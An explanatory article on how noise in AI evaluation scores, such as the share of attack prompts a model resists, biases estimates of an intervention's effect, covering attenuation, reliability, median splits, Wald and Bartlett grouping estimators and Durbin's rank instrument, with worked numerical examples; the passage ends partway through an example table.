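# Estimating an intervention's effect when the evaluation score used to group models is noisy

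## The score, its noise and the effects researchers want to estimate

An evaluation of an AI model is a standard test that produces a score, such as the share of attacks the model resists. Safety researchers use these scores to rank models or split them into a high half and a low half, and then estimate the effect of an intervention, such as a warning in the prompt or an extra round of refusal training. The same model scores a little higher or lower by chance on a second run or with new questions of the same kind, and this error can carry over into the estimated effect. Statisticians treat this as measurement error in an explanatory variable. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces one standard correction back to Spearman in 1904.

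Suppose a team runs each of 40 language models once through 100 attack prompts, and the average model resists 20% of the attacks. The team splits the models at the median score, gives every model a new safety prompt, and reports that the prompt reduces harmful output twice as much in the low half as in the high half. That may be true, but if the models' true resistance rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, noise in the scores puts roughly one model in five in the wrong half, and part of the score gap between the halves is due to luck.

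*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that work with external tools, gave 13 models a safety prompt, and the effect varied between them. Attack success fell by 8.98% for o4-mini and by 2.86% for Grok-4. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, ranked nine models by overall score and compared how the top four and the bottom five recover from errors. The median score was 74.9 and the median absolute deviation was 6.4, so at least half of the models scored within 6.4 points of the median, which is the top score in the lower group. A few points of noise can move a model that close to the cut into the other group.

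### The measurement model

Two equations describe the situation. For each model in the panel,

x = θ + e

y = α + βθ + u

Here x is the observed score from one run, θ is the true score, which is the model's average over unlimited repetitions of the evaluation, and e is the noise, the part of x due to chance. The outcome the researchers care about, such as harmful answers per thousand conversations, is y. The coefficient β is the change in y per point of true score, α is a constant, and u is the combined effect of all other influences on y.

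The equations rest on four assumptions. First, noise averages to zero at every true score, so scores are not systematically too high or too low for either strong or weak models. Second, noise is unrelated to u, so models that get lucky on the test do not tend to have better or worse outcomes for other reasons. Third, the outcome changes by the same β for each point of true score, over the whole range. Fourth, u is unrelated to θ, so models with high true scores do not differ from models with low ones in other ways that affect the outcome. This last assumption is the least plausible for real AI models, because developers who train for safety tend to take other safety measures too.

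Many AI tests use one language model to judge another's answers, which can break the assumption that noise is unrelated to u. If the same judge marks both the safety score and the outcome, and it over-rates one model's style of answer, the error enters both x and y. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, warns that correlations among benchmarks with the same default judge could partly reflect the judge's behaviour.

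Reliability, written λ, is the share of the variance of observed scores that comes from true scores:

λ = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(e))

λ runs from 0, when scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. The University of Toronto's *Ignoring Measurement Error* (2022), a set of lecture slides, shows that λ equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores. If two measurements of the same models have independent noise of equal variance, λ also equals the correlation between them. Researchers can then estimate λ without observing the true scores, θ, by running the test twice and correlating the results.

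Estimates of this noise can mislead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes a study of LLM judges in which 99.8% of the repeat judgments were at first byte-identical, so the noise appeared to be zero. The software between the researcher and the models had cached the earlier responses. Coefficients of internal consistency need only one run, but they can fail to show how often a judge errs. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), one such coefficient (KR-20) was 0.5223 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the marking and 0.5231 when the marks were free of error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) puts reliability at 0.70 to 0.90 for established psychological tests of humans and well below that for many measurements of language models under realistic conditions.

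### Where noise comes from and how test length sets reliability

The formulas on which later studies of evaluation noise build come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite pool of similar questions, so that the true score is the model's average over the whole pool. For a test of n questions with K sampled answers to each, the noise variance is

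Var(e) = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

The variance between questions arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, and the variance within questions arises because the model can answer the same question differently each time. With pass/fail marks and one answer per question, the two parts add up to θ(1 − θ), so the noise variance is θ(1 − θ)/n.

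The true score depends on the pool of questions it covers. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the test's fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider pool of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy. A researcher who cares only about the fixed questions can leave the variance between questions out of the noise. Claims about a model's safety rarely concern only a hundred particular prompts, so the true score here is the generalized one, and variation from sampling the questions counts as noise.

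Reliability follows from the formula once the spread of true scores is known. Take the hard safety test again, with true pass rates that have mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05. The variance of true scores is 0.05² = 0.0025. The average of θ(1 − θ) over the panel is 0.20 − (0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.1575. With 100 prompts the noise variance is therefore 0.001575, and

λ = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.001575) ≈ 0.61

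With 1,000 prompts the noise variance falls to 0.0001575 and λ rises to about 0.94. For this panel, λ = n/(n + 63), where n is the number of prompts. If true scores and noise are both roughly normal, a median split puts about 21% of the models in the wrong half at λ = 0.61 and about 8% at λ = 0.94.

Some widely used benchmarks have far fewer than 100 items. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 30, so one answer moves the score by more than three points (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*). With 30 items, the example panel would have a reliability of about 0.32. For comparing two models, Miller recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. In his worked example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability takes 969 questions.

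The constant 63 depends on the panel as well as the test. If the true pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the constant would be 399, and 1,000 prompts would give a λ of only 0.71. Leading models tend to have pass rates that are close together. When Anand restricted a panel to ten current frontier models, the share of score variation due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of four question sets.

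Miller's formula can also overstate the noise that matters for a panel. When every model answers the same questions, an easy set of questions raises all the scores together, and a shift shared by the whole panel doesn't change the ranking or the slope. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two similar models on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. If the two models' noise were independent, the variance would be twice that. If the same held for the example, the noise variance would halve and λ with 100 prompts would be about 0.76. However, Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the rule would need to be checked on safety tests.

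Related questions make a score noisier than the number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage gets several answers wrong at once. Miller found that the standard error was 1.34 points when this grouping was taken into account and 0.44 when it wasn't. By that estimate, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A safety test that rewords the same few dozen attacks has the same problem, so its length is a poor guide to its reliability.

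Repeated answers reduce only the variance within questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the noise variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang measured both sources of noise in practice and found that, for differences between models on shared questions, randomness in the answers usually contributes more than the sampling of questions. Averaging several answers per question is then well worth the extra sampling. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero is no substitute, because it changes the behaviour under test, and Miller shows a case where it triples the smallest achievable variance.

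Safety scores have a lot of this randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority label of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scored models on a scale from 0 to 100 in ten runs. For the safe models, a single run differed from the ten-run mean by 8.3 points on average, and the mean of nine of the runs differed from it by 0.9 points. The 0.9 understates the error, because those nine runs also make up most of the ten-run mean. If the runs are independent, the 8.3 implies that the mean of nine new runs would typically miss the true score by about 2.9 points.

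Grading is a source of error that longer tests do not average away. Anand had nine LLM judges rate 42 systems (14 models under three prompt configurations each) and separated the variation due to the systems from the variation due to particular judges over-rating or under-rating particular systems. With a single judge, reliability approaches

Var(system) / (Var(system) + Var(system by judge))

however many questions the test contains. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, that ceiling was 0.600 across all nine judges and 0.798 across the six current ones. The ceiling depends on the marking scheme. When the judges chose between two answers instead of rating each alone, it rose to 0.986, although the answer in first position then won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer in second position. A judge's quirks also spoil the test-twice recipe for λ, since two runs with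 the same judge share the same error and correlate too well.

Differences in procedure between testers behave much the same way. Dong and colleagues list four scores for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on the science test GPQA Diamond: 65.2%, 59.09%, 55.7% and 40.2%. They attribute the spread to random output and small tests, but a gap of 25 points is much too large for chance alone. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, for which Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Prompts, settings or methods of reading off the answer must have differed. These differences become noise in a panel that takes its scores from several publications. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends comparing models within each prompt setting, using the same grid of prompt configurations for every model.

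### Three quantities a study may be after

A study's estimand is the quantity it aims to estimate. Researchers who work with model scores use at least three different estimands, and the harm from noise depends on which one they are estimating.

In some studies, the score measures how much of an intervention each model effectively received. For example, a developer trains several models to refuse harmful requests, and the training works better on some than on others. Their refusal scores after training measure that difference. The estimand is β, the effect on the outcome per point of true score.

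Other studies test whether an intervention helps some kinds of model more than others, using a score measured before the intervention. If treatment changes the outcome of a model with true baseline θ by γ + δθ, the estimand is δ. The study with the median split is an example. It has its own complication, regression to the mean. A model with an extreme first score tends to score closer to the average on the next run, with or without treatment.

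The intervention is often not randomly assigned. For example, some developers adopt a safety method and others do not, and researchers compare treated and untreated models with equal observed scores. With D = 1 for a treated model and D = 0 for an untreated one, the equation becomes y = α + τD + βθ + u, where τ is the estimand. The score is only a control here, but the comparison is weak because two models with equal observed scores may have different true scores.

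### Attenuation in ordinary regression

The influence of noise is easiest to see in β, the effect per point of true score. In the example used from here on, true scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so λ = 100/125 = 0.8. β is −0.5, so each point of true safety score lowers the harm outcome by half a point.

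A researcher who regresses y on x by ordinary least squares gets a slope that tends to Cov(x, y)/Var(x) as the panel grows. Substituting the two equations gives

Cov(x, y) = Cov(θ + e, α + βθ + u) = β Var(θ)

because every other term is zero under the assumptions. Dividing by Var(x) gives

slope → β Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(e)) = λβ

In the running example, the regression slope tends to 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards zero "attenuation". It happens because some models with high observed scores had a lucky run. Models with an observed score of 70, for example, have true scores that average 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66. That is 16 points above the panel's mean score, so their average outcome is 0.5 × 16 = 8 points below the panel's mean outcome. Their observed score is 20 points above the mean score, so the slope is −8/20 = −0.4.

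An estimate is consistent if it converges on the true value as the number of models grows. This one converges on the wrong value, and adding models does not correct it, because each new score is as noisy as the others and λ does not change. A larger panel also narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the interval can exclude the true one. Suppose u has a standard deviation of 5. With 25 models, the usual 95% interval around an estimate of −0.4 runs from about −0.59 to −0.21 and contains the true value of −0.5. With 400 models, it runs from about −0.45 to −0.35 and excludes the true value.

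More items per model do help, because they shrink the noise itself.

| Test length | Standard deviation of noise | λ | Slope the regression tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 2 times | 3.5 | 0.89 | −0.44 |
| 4 times | 2.5 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 0.98 | −0.49 |

The table assumes that all the noise averages out over items, but with a single judge some would remain. At Anand's lower ceiling for MT-Bench, even a test with unlimited items would give a slope of 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30.

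The University of Toronto slides show that noise in the outcome y merges with u, which widens the uncertainty but leaves the slope consistent, provided that the noise is unrelated to the true score. Attenuation also cannot create an effect where none exists, since λ times zero is zero. Neither result holds if the noise in x is related to u, as with a shared judge. The slope then tends to λβ + Cov(e, u)/Var(x). A covariance of 12.5 would move the slope in the running example from −0.4 to −0.3, and if β were zero, the estimated effect would tend to 0.1.

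If λ is known, dividing the estimate by λ corrects it, giving −0.4/0.8 = −0.5. If the value used for λ is wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too. A researcher who took reliability to be 0.6 instead of 0.8 would report −0.67, overstating the size of the effect.

### Other causes, and the definition of an instrument

Even a perfect score gives a causal effect only if u is unrelated to θ. The textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* gives the example of schooling and wages. Able people stay in school longer and would earn more anyway, so the slope of wages on schooling combines the effects of schooling and ability. For AI models, a developer with a large safety team may raise true scores through training and also reduce harm through monitoring, which the score does not measure. Suppose this makes the covariance of θ and u −20 in the running example. A regression on true scores would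 then tend to −0.5 − 20/100 = −0.7, and a regression on observed scores to 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.56. Removing the noise would give a consistent estimate of the slope on θ, but not of the effect of safety training. It would move the estimate from −0.56 to −0.7, further from the causal effect of −0.5.

An instrument is a variable z that separates the useful variation in a score from the rest. It has to meet two conditions:

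1. It is related to the true score, so that Cov(z, θ) is not zero.
2. It is unrelated to the score's noise and to the other causes of the outcome, so that Cov(z, e) and Cov(z, u) are both zero.

The instrumental-variable estimate is the ratio Cov(z, y)/Cov(z, x). Substituting the two equations gives

Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, x) = (β Cov(z, θ) + Cov(z, u)) / (Cov(z, θ) + Cov(z, e))

and under the two conditions this is β. The observed score cannot serve as its own instrument, since its covariance with its own noise is 25 in the running example. Putting z = x into the ratio just returns the regression slope of −0.4.

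Instruments are hard to find, and they make estimates less precise. The chapter's main example is David Card's 1995 study of 3,010 young men in the United States, which used growing up near a college as an instrument for years of education. Ordinary regression estimated the return to a year of schooling at 0.074 in log wages, with a standard error of 0.004. The instrumental-variable estimate was 0.132, but its standard error was 0.049, about twelve times the regression's, so its confidence interval includes the regression estimate.

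When a score is noisy, *Instrumental Variables* describes a second measurement of the same quantity as a common choice of instrument, provided its error is independent of the error in the first. In the running example, such a second score has a covariance of 100 with the first score and −50 with the outcome, and dividing −50 by 100 recovers the true effect of −0.5. This method corrects only for noise. When the example includes the large safety teams again, the second score's covariance with the outcome becomes −70 and the estimate becomes −0.7.

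## Theory: comparing group means when groups come from the same noisy score

A second score with independent noise requires a second evaluation, and many studies have only one score per model. An alternative is to split the models into a high group and a low group and compare the group means. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a method of this kind in 1940. It works if the groups are formed without reference to the noise, because the noise should then largely cancel out in an average over many models. This condition usually fails when the groups come from the same noisy score.

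### Wald's estimator and its two requirements

Older methods for fitting a line to two noisy variables needed assumptions about the noise. Adcock, in the 1870s, took the two noise variances to be equal, and Kummel took their ratio to be known, according to Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*. Wald (1940), in *The fitting of straight lines if both variables are subject to error*, saw no justification for such assumptions and suggested a procedure that does without them:

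1. Put the models in order of score.
2. Split them into a lower half L and an upper half U.
3. Calculate the mean score and the mean outcome of each half.
4. Divide the difference in mean outcomes by the difference in mean scores.

In symbols, with bars for group means, the estimate is

b = (ȳ_U − ȳ_L) / (x̄_U − x̄_L)

Two points determine a line, as Dhrymes (2003), in *Tests for Endogeneity and Instrument Suitability*, puts the idea, and here the two points are the group means. Substituting the measurement model x = θ + e and y = α + βθ + u gives

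b = [β(θ̄_U − θ̄_L) + (ū_U − ū_L)] / [(θ̄_U − θ̄_L) + (ē_U − ē_L)]

The estimate tends to β if the differences in ū and ē shrink to zero as the panel grows and the difference in θ̄ does not. Wald's two requirements are meant to ensure this. The groups must be formed independently of the noise, so that the average noise in each tends to zero, and the difference between their mean true scores must not shrink to zero as the panel grows.

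Assigning models to groups by coin toss would make the groups independent of the noise, but their mean true scores would converge as the panel grew. The estimate would then be one chance difference divided by another, and it would not converge to any value. Splitting the panel by true score keeps the groups independent of the noise and their mean true scores apart. In the running example, where true scores have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, noise has standard deviation 5 and β is −0.5, the mean true scores of the two halves would differ by 16.0 points. The noise would average out, so the mean observed scores would also differ by 16.0 points. The mean outcomes would differ by −8.0, giving an estimate of −8.0/16.0 = −0.5.

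Wald's grouping is an instrumental variable. If z is 1 for models in the upper half and −1 for models in the lower half, Cov(z, y)/Cov(z, x) equals Wald's ratio. Dhrymes credits Wald with inventing instrumental variables without being aware of the general concept.

Nobody knows the order of the true scores, so models have to be grouped by their observed scores. Gillard reports that Wald proved this grouping is at least approximately the same as grouping by true scores. The approximation gets worse as more models lie close enough to the cut for noise to move them across it.

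### What a median split does to the noise

Suppose a researcher splits the panel in the running example at the median observed score. A model with a true score of 48 can land in the upper half after a lucky run, and one with a true score of 52 can land in the lower half after an unlucky run. On average, observed scores are therefore above true scores in the upper half and below them in the lower half. In a large panel, the averages are as follows.

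| | Lower half | Upper half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean observed score | 41.1 | 58.9 | 17.8 |
| Mean true score | 42.9 | 57.1 | 14.3 |
| Mean noise | −1.8 | +1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mean outcome, relative to the whole panel | +3.6 | −3.6 | −7.1 |

The outcome depends on the true score, so the gap in outcomes is −0.5 × 14.3 = −7.1. Dividing this by the observed score gap of 17.8 gives −0.4, the same estimate as ordinary regression gave. Adding models does not correct the estimate, because noise in the score affects how the new models are grouped in the same way.

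Models placed in the wrong half make up about 15% of each group and account for half of the upper group's average noise of 1.8. The misplaced models in the upper half had noise of +6.0 on average. The correctly placed ones had noise of only about +1.0, but there are nearly six times as many of them, so they contribute as much to the average. Their noise was positive on average because a model with a true score of 52, for example, stays in the upper half only if its noise was not too negative. A researcher who could identify the misplaced models and drop them would still get an estimate of about −0.45.

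### Why the split gives the same answer as regression

The match with regression follows from a property of normal distributions. When true scores and noise are both normal and independent of each other, the expected true score is a straight line in the observed score:

E(θ | x) = 50 + 0.8 (x − 50)

The slope of the line is the reliability, λ. Averaging the equation over any group of models picked by observed score gives

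mean true score = 50 + 0.8 × (mean observed score − 50)

So if a researcher forms any two groups from the observed score, the true gap is λ times the observed gap and the estimate tends to λβ, regardless of where the cuts are.

In 1949, Bartlett proposed a popular refinement, which divides the ordered observations into three groups and draws the line through the means of the outer two. Grouping by observed score still biases the estimate, even though this method leaves out the middle models, which are the most likely to change sides because of noise. Bartlett's aim was a more efficient estimate, meaning one with less random variation. Gillard reports that Nair and Banerjee showed Bartlett's method was more efficient than Wald's in a model that treats the true values as fixed. In the running example, using the outer thirds instead of halves would cut the variance of the estimate by about a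 fifth if the groups could be formed by true score. With groups formed by observed score, the estimate still varies less, but around the same wrong value.

| Groups compared | Observed gap | True gap | Gap in outcomes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 17.8 | 14.3 | −7.1 | −0.40 |
| Top and bottom thirds | 24.4 | 19.5 | −9.8 | −0.40 |
| Top and bottom fifths | 31.3 | 25.0 | −12.5 | −0.40 |
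| Top and bottom tenths | 39.2 | 31.4 | −15.7 | −0.40 |

Noise adds more points to the observed gap in scores when the groups are more extreme. It accounts for 7.8 points of the gap between the top and bottom tenths, compared with 3.6 points between the halves. The gap in outcomes also grows, which can make a comparison of extremes look more convincing, but the effect per point stays at −0.4.

If the data are normal, a median split has the same bias as regression, but its variance is about 57% larger, so it needs about 157 models to match the precision of a regression on 100. A researcher who has one noisy score and doesn't know its reliability gains nothing by splitting the panel before estimating a slope.

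### Neyman and Scott's condition

Wald gave sufficient conditions for an estimate based on a split on observed values to be consistent. Neyman and Scott (1951), in *On Certain Methods of Estimating the Linear Structural Relation*, later found necessary and sufficient conditions, and allowed noise in the score to be correlated with noise in the outcome.

The version in Gillard's review uses two fixed cuts, a and b, with a no greater than b. Models with x ≤ a form the low group, models with x > b form the high group, and the researcher drops any in between. A median split is the case a = b. Suppose the noise always lies between −c and d, and that these are the tightest such limits. The estimate is consistent if and only if

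P(a − d < θ < a + c) = 0 and P(b − d < θ < b + c) = 0

In words, there must be no true scores within the noise's reach of either cut. (Gillard prints c and d the other way round, which makes no difference if the noise reaches equally far in both directions.)

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose there is a single cut at 50 and noise of up to 5 points either way. A model with a true score of 60 is always in the upper group, so its noise there averages zero. A model with a true score of 52 is in the upper group only if its noise is above −2, so its noise when it is in that group is positive on average. Every model with a true score within 5 points of the cut widens the gap in average noise between the groups, and no model narrows it. The gap is therefore zero only if no model is that close to the cut. The condition is unnecessary only when β is zero, because the estimate then tends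 to zero anyway.

Neyman and Scott concluded that splits on observed values give consistent estimates "in very exceptional cases only". Normal noise never meets the condition for consistency, because it is unbounded and could move any true score across the cut. A model that truly resists 20% of attacks could, with extreme luck, resist none or all of a random sample of 100 prompts. Strictly speaking, pass rates therefore also fail the condition unless every model has a true pass rate of 0% or 100%. In practice, such extreme draws are so rare that they hardly affect the estimate, and the number of models within a few standard deviations of the cut matters much more.

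The condition does hold for a panel of two well-separated clusters with bounded noise. Suppose half the models have a true score of 40 and half have 60, and the noise is spread evenly between −8.66 and +8.66. The variances of the true scores and the noise are again 100 and 25, so λ is still 0.8. The observed scores of the weaker models run from 31.3 to 48.7 and those of the stronger models from 51.3 to 68.7, so a cut at 50 puts every model in the right group. The group means differ by 20 points in both true and observed scores and by −10 in outcomes, so the estimate is −0.5. Regression on the same data still tends to −0.4.

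The position of the cut matters a great deal when the data are not normal. The next table adds a third panel, in which 80% of the models have a true score of 50, 10% have 27.6 and 10% have 72.4. The noise is bounded as before, and the reliability is 0.8 in all three panels.

| True scores | Regression | Halves | Top and bottom thirds | Top and bottom tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with normal noise | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
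| Two clusters | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| One central bunch and a few outliers | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

In the two-cluster panel, Bartlett's thirds make a consistent estimate biased because the cuts now run through the clusters. The researcher keeps the unluckiest of the weak models and the luckiest of the strong ones. In the panel with a central bunch, 80% of the models differ only by luck and the median cuts through the middle of them, so splitting there gives a much worse estimate than regression does. Comparing the outliers at each end gives the right answer, because no true scores lie near those two cuts. A researcher therefore can't predict how biased a split will be from reliability alone.

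Unbounded noise distorts the estimate less when the clusters are far apart. With true scores of 40 and 60 and normal noise of standard deviation 5, the median split puts about 2% of the models in the wrong half and gives an estimate of −0.47. With a noise standard deviation of 3.3, the clusters are six standard deviations apart and the estimate is within half a percent of −0.5.

In a large panel, the observed scores near the cut give a rough check on whether noise could have put models in the wrong group. If some true scores are close enough to the cut for noise to move them across it, some observed scores should fall near it too. A wide gap around the cut is therefore reassuring, unlike a crowd of scores there. In a small panel, a gap can appear by chance. Many of the scores in *Agent-Diff* are within a few points of the cut, so they look more like the central bunch than like two clusters.

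### The size and direction of the bias

A later analysis by Pakes (1982), in *On the asymptotic bias of Wald-type estimators of a straight line*, gives the limit of Wald's estimator when the groups come from observed scores. In the version that Gillard reports, it amounts to

b → β × true gap / (true gap + noise gap)

where the noise gap is the mean noise in the upper group minus the mean noise in the lower group. In the running example, this is −0.5 × 14.3/(14.3 + 3.6) = −0.4. The noise gap is positive whenever there are models within reach of the cut, so the estimate has the right sign and is too close to zero.

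Pakes and Gillard disagree about how much this matters. Pakes considered other statisticians' detailed work on the finite-sample properties of Wald's estimator unnecessary because the estimator is inconsistent. Gillard replies that if the noise is small enough for the observed order to be roughly the true order, the noise gap should be negligible and the estimate respectable. For normal data, the size of the error depends on the reliability λ. A median split understates the effect by only 2% when λ is 0.98, but by 39% when it is 0.61, as in the hundred-prompt safety test.

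Pakes's result about direction depends on the noise being unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. If the same LLM judge scores both the grouping evaluation and the outcome, models that it over-rates are more likely to be placed in the upper group, and for normally distributed data the median split converges to the same wrong value as regression. Two well-separated clusters avoid this problem too, because the noise then doesn't affect which group a model is placed in.

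There is a deeper reason why no way of cutting up the data can succeed when everything is normal. A joint normal distribution of x and y is completely described by two means, two variances and a covariance, and the measurement model has six unknowns. Gillard and Iles (2006), in *Variance Covariance Matrices for Linear Regression with Errors in both Variables*, show that there is then no unique solution without a further assumption. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 5 for u, the variance of x is 125, the variance of y is 50 and their covariance is −50. These three different situations produce exactly those numbers:

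| β | Variance of true scores | Variance of noise | Variance of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 125 | 0 | 30 |
| −0.5 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| −0.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10 |

Any slope from −0.4 to −1.0 fits the data from a single run equally well, however many models the panel has and however the researcher groups or weights them. This is also true of Durbin's method, which weights each model by its rank on the observed score. The median split always gives the slope at the end of the range that corresponds to zero noise.

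This explains a finding by Carter and Blalock (1970), in *Underestimation of Error in Wald-Bartlett Slope Estimation*. Researchers had been using slopes from Wald's and Bartlett's methods to work out how noisy their measurements were. With an estimated slope b, the calculation is

estimated noise variance = Var(x) − Cov(x, y)/b

Carter and Blalock found that it grossly underestimates the noise, and does so more as the noise increases. In the running example, the median split gives an estimated noise variance of 125 − (−50)/(−0.4) = 0, but the true value is 25. If the true value were 100, the slope would tend to −0.25 and the estimate would still be 0. A researcher who used this as a check would conclude that the evaluation was perfectly reliable, however noisy it was.

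Data that are not normal contain more information. If the true scores are skewed, for example, methods based on third moments (averages of cubes and similar products) can be consistent without grouping. Gillard describes one by Scott, and Gillard and Iles advise caution with estimators of this type. Third moments provide little information when scores are nearly symmetric, and they are hard to estimate from a few dozen models.

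The other option is to use information from outside x and y, such as a known value of λ or groups formed from a second run. *On the grouped LSE under an errors-in-variables model* (Akritas, 1996) forms the groups on another explanatory variable measured without error. Grouping on a second run or a separate variable is harmless because luck on the first run no longer determines which group a model is in.

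### Small panels

Panels of AI models are often small, so an estimator's errors in small samples matter as well as its consistency. Richardson and Wu (1970) derived the distribution of the least-squares slope for samples of a given size and compared its errors with those of a grouping estimator. When there was no variation within the groups, grouping always reduced the relative bias and generally reduced the mean-square error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value). Grouping could increase the mean-square error when the variation within groups was large.

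Suppose a researcher in the running example could split the models by their true scores, which would remove the bias completely. By the usual large-sample formulas, the typical error (the square root of the mean-square error) with 13 models would be about 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the biased regression. The two methods have equal typical errors at about 25 models. With 400 models, the typical error is about 0.04 for the split by true score, while the regression's has leveled off at about 0.10.

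So in a panel of 13 models, the size of *MCP-SafetyBench*'s, even a perfect grouping would do slightly worse than ordinary regression at this level of noise. With normal data, a median split on the observed score does worse than regression at any panel size, because it has the same bias and a larger variance. If an estimate from a small panel is mostly chance, removing the bias will not make it reliable. Using more prompts per model reduces the bias and part of the random variation.

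### The raw gap between groups

The gap between the group means is still a correct comparison of the groups as observed. In the running example, models in the upper half by observed score have outcomes 7.1 points lower, on average, than models in the lower half. If a buyer tests new models from the same population once and picks those that score above 50, this gap is the right prediction of the benefit, because the buyer is also selecting on a noisy score.

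A developer considering more safety training instead needs to know the effect of raising a model's true score. Raising it by ten points would reduce the harm outcome by 5 points, but the estimate of −0.4 per point predicts a reduction of 4. The estimate is too small because it comes from dividing a correct gap in outcomes by a gap in scores that is partly luck.

The raw gap should be reported as the gap between groups defined by one run of a particular test, because a different test of the same ability would give a different gap for the same models. Splitting the panel by true score would give a gap of 8.0, so the observed gap of 7.1 understates the difference between the truly stronger and weaker halves by about 11%. For normal data, noise shrinks the gap between groups of a given size to √λ times its true value, and the effect per point to λ times its true value.

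The same distinction applies when the outcome is the benefit of an intervention. Suppose a safety prompt's benefit changes by δ for each point of true baseline score, and researchers measure that benefit without reusing the noisy baseline score. The average benefit then differs by 14.3δ between the two observed halves. That difference is correct for those halves, but dividing it by the observed gap of 17.8 gives a slope of 0.8δ per point instead of δ.

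### Comparing the top group with the bottom group

Epidemiologists often face this problem because they sort people into three, four or five groups by an exposure, such as nutrient intake, and compare the highest group with the lowest. In *Categorizing a continuous predictor subject to measurement error*, Blas Achic, Wang and colleagues (2018) accept this practice and try to recover the comparison that the true exposure would have given. They point out that substituting the noisy measurement for the true exposure generally gives inconsistent estimates for both the categories and the underlying slope.

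Their main simulation has a yes-or-no outcome and 500 people. True exposures and noise both have a variance of 1, so λ is 0.5. Each unit of true exposure multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.5. With five equal groups formed from the true exposure, the log odds rise from −0.98 in the bottom group to 0.14 in the top one, so the odds are about 3.1 times as high at the top. Shrinking the difference by the square root of λ suggests that groups formed from the noisy measurement would show a ratio of only about 2.2. (The square-root rule is approximate here, since the outcome is not linear in exposure.)

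Estimating how many units are in the wrong group and adjusting for that number does not recover the true gap, because misplaced units are not typical of their true group. In the running example, a model with a true score of 51 is much more likely to fall into the lower half than one with a true score of 70, and it also has a worse expected outcome. Statisticians call this differential error, meaning that misplacement is related to the outcome even among models that belong in the same half. If 15% of each half is misplaced and a researcher treats those models as typical, the corrected gap in outcomes is about −10.1. The gap between the true halves is −8.0, so the correction overshoots and leaves a larger error than making no correction.

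Blas Achic and colleagues use the continuous score instead. For a linear effect and no other explanatory variables, their method works like this:

1. Estimate the effect per point of true score with a method that allows for noise. In the running example, this could be −0.4/0.8 = −0.5.
2. Estimate the distribution of the true score given each observed score. Here it is normal, with mean 50 + 0.8(x − 50) and standard deviation 4.5.
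3. Use that distribution to calculate the chance that each model belongs in each true group, and the average true score in each group.
4. Combine these with the effect per point to get the expected difference in outcomes between the true groups.

For the top and bottom fifths, this gives a difference of −14.0, compared with −12.5 when the groups are based directly on the observed score. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, Blas Achic and colleagues report that the method performs well on bias and confidence interval coverage.

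The method needs information about the noise, either from the study itself (repeated measurements, for example) or from another study. Information from another study must be transportable, meaning that the borrowed quantities are the same in both studies. This condition is hard to meet in AI evaluations because the same test is less reliable for similar models than for varied ones. Using a benchmark's published reliability for a broad mix of models would therefore undercorrect a comparison among frontier models that perform almost equally well.

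## Theory: using a model's rank as an instrument

A median split uses only whether each model's score lies above or below the median. In *Errors in Variables* (1954), James Durbin proposed using the full ranking instead. His estimator divides the covariance of rank and outcome by the covariance of rank and score, which makes it an instrumental-variable estimate with rank as the instrument. It recovers β if the rank is unrelated to the noise in the score, but a rank computed from the noisy score itself rarely meets this condition.

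### How the estimator works

Gillard writes Durbin's estimator as

b = Σ i y₍ᵢ₎ / Σ i x₍ᵢ₎

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score in the panel and y₍ᵢ₎ is the same model's outcome. The formula assumes scores and outcomes measured from their means, since otherwise the constant α would enter the answer. Subtracting the average rank from each rank has the same effect, as in this invented panel of five models.

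| Rank | Rank minus average | Score | Harmful answers per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 35 | 31 |
| 2 | −1 | 44 | 29 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 24 |
| 4 | +1 | 57 | 23 |
| 5 | +2 | 64 | 18 |

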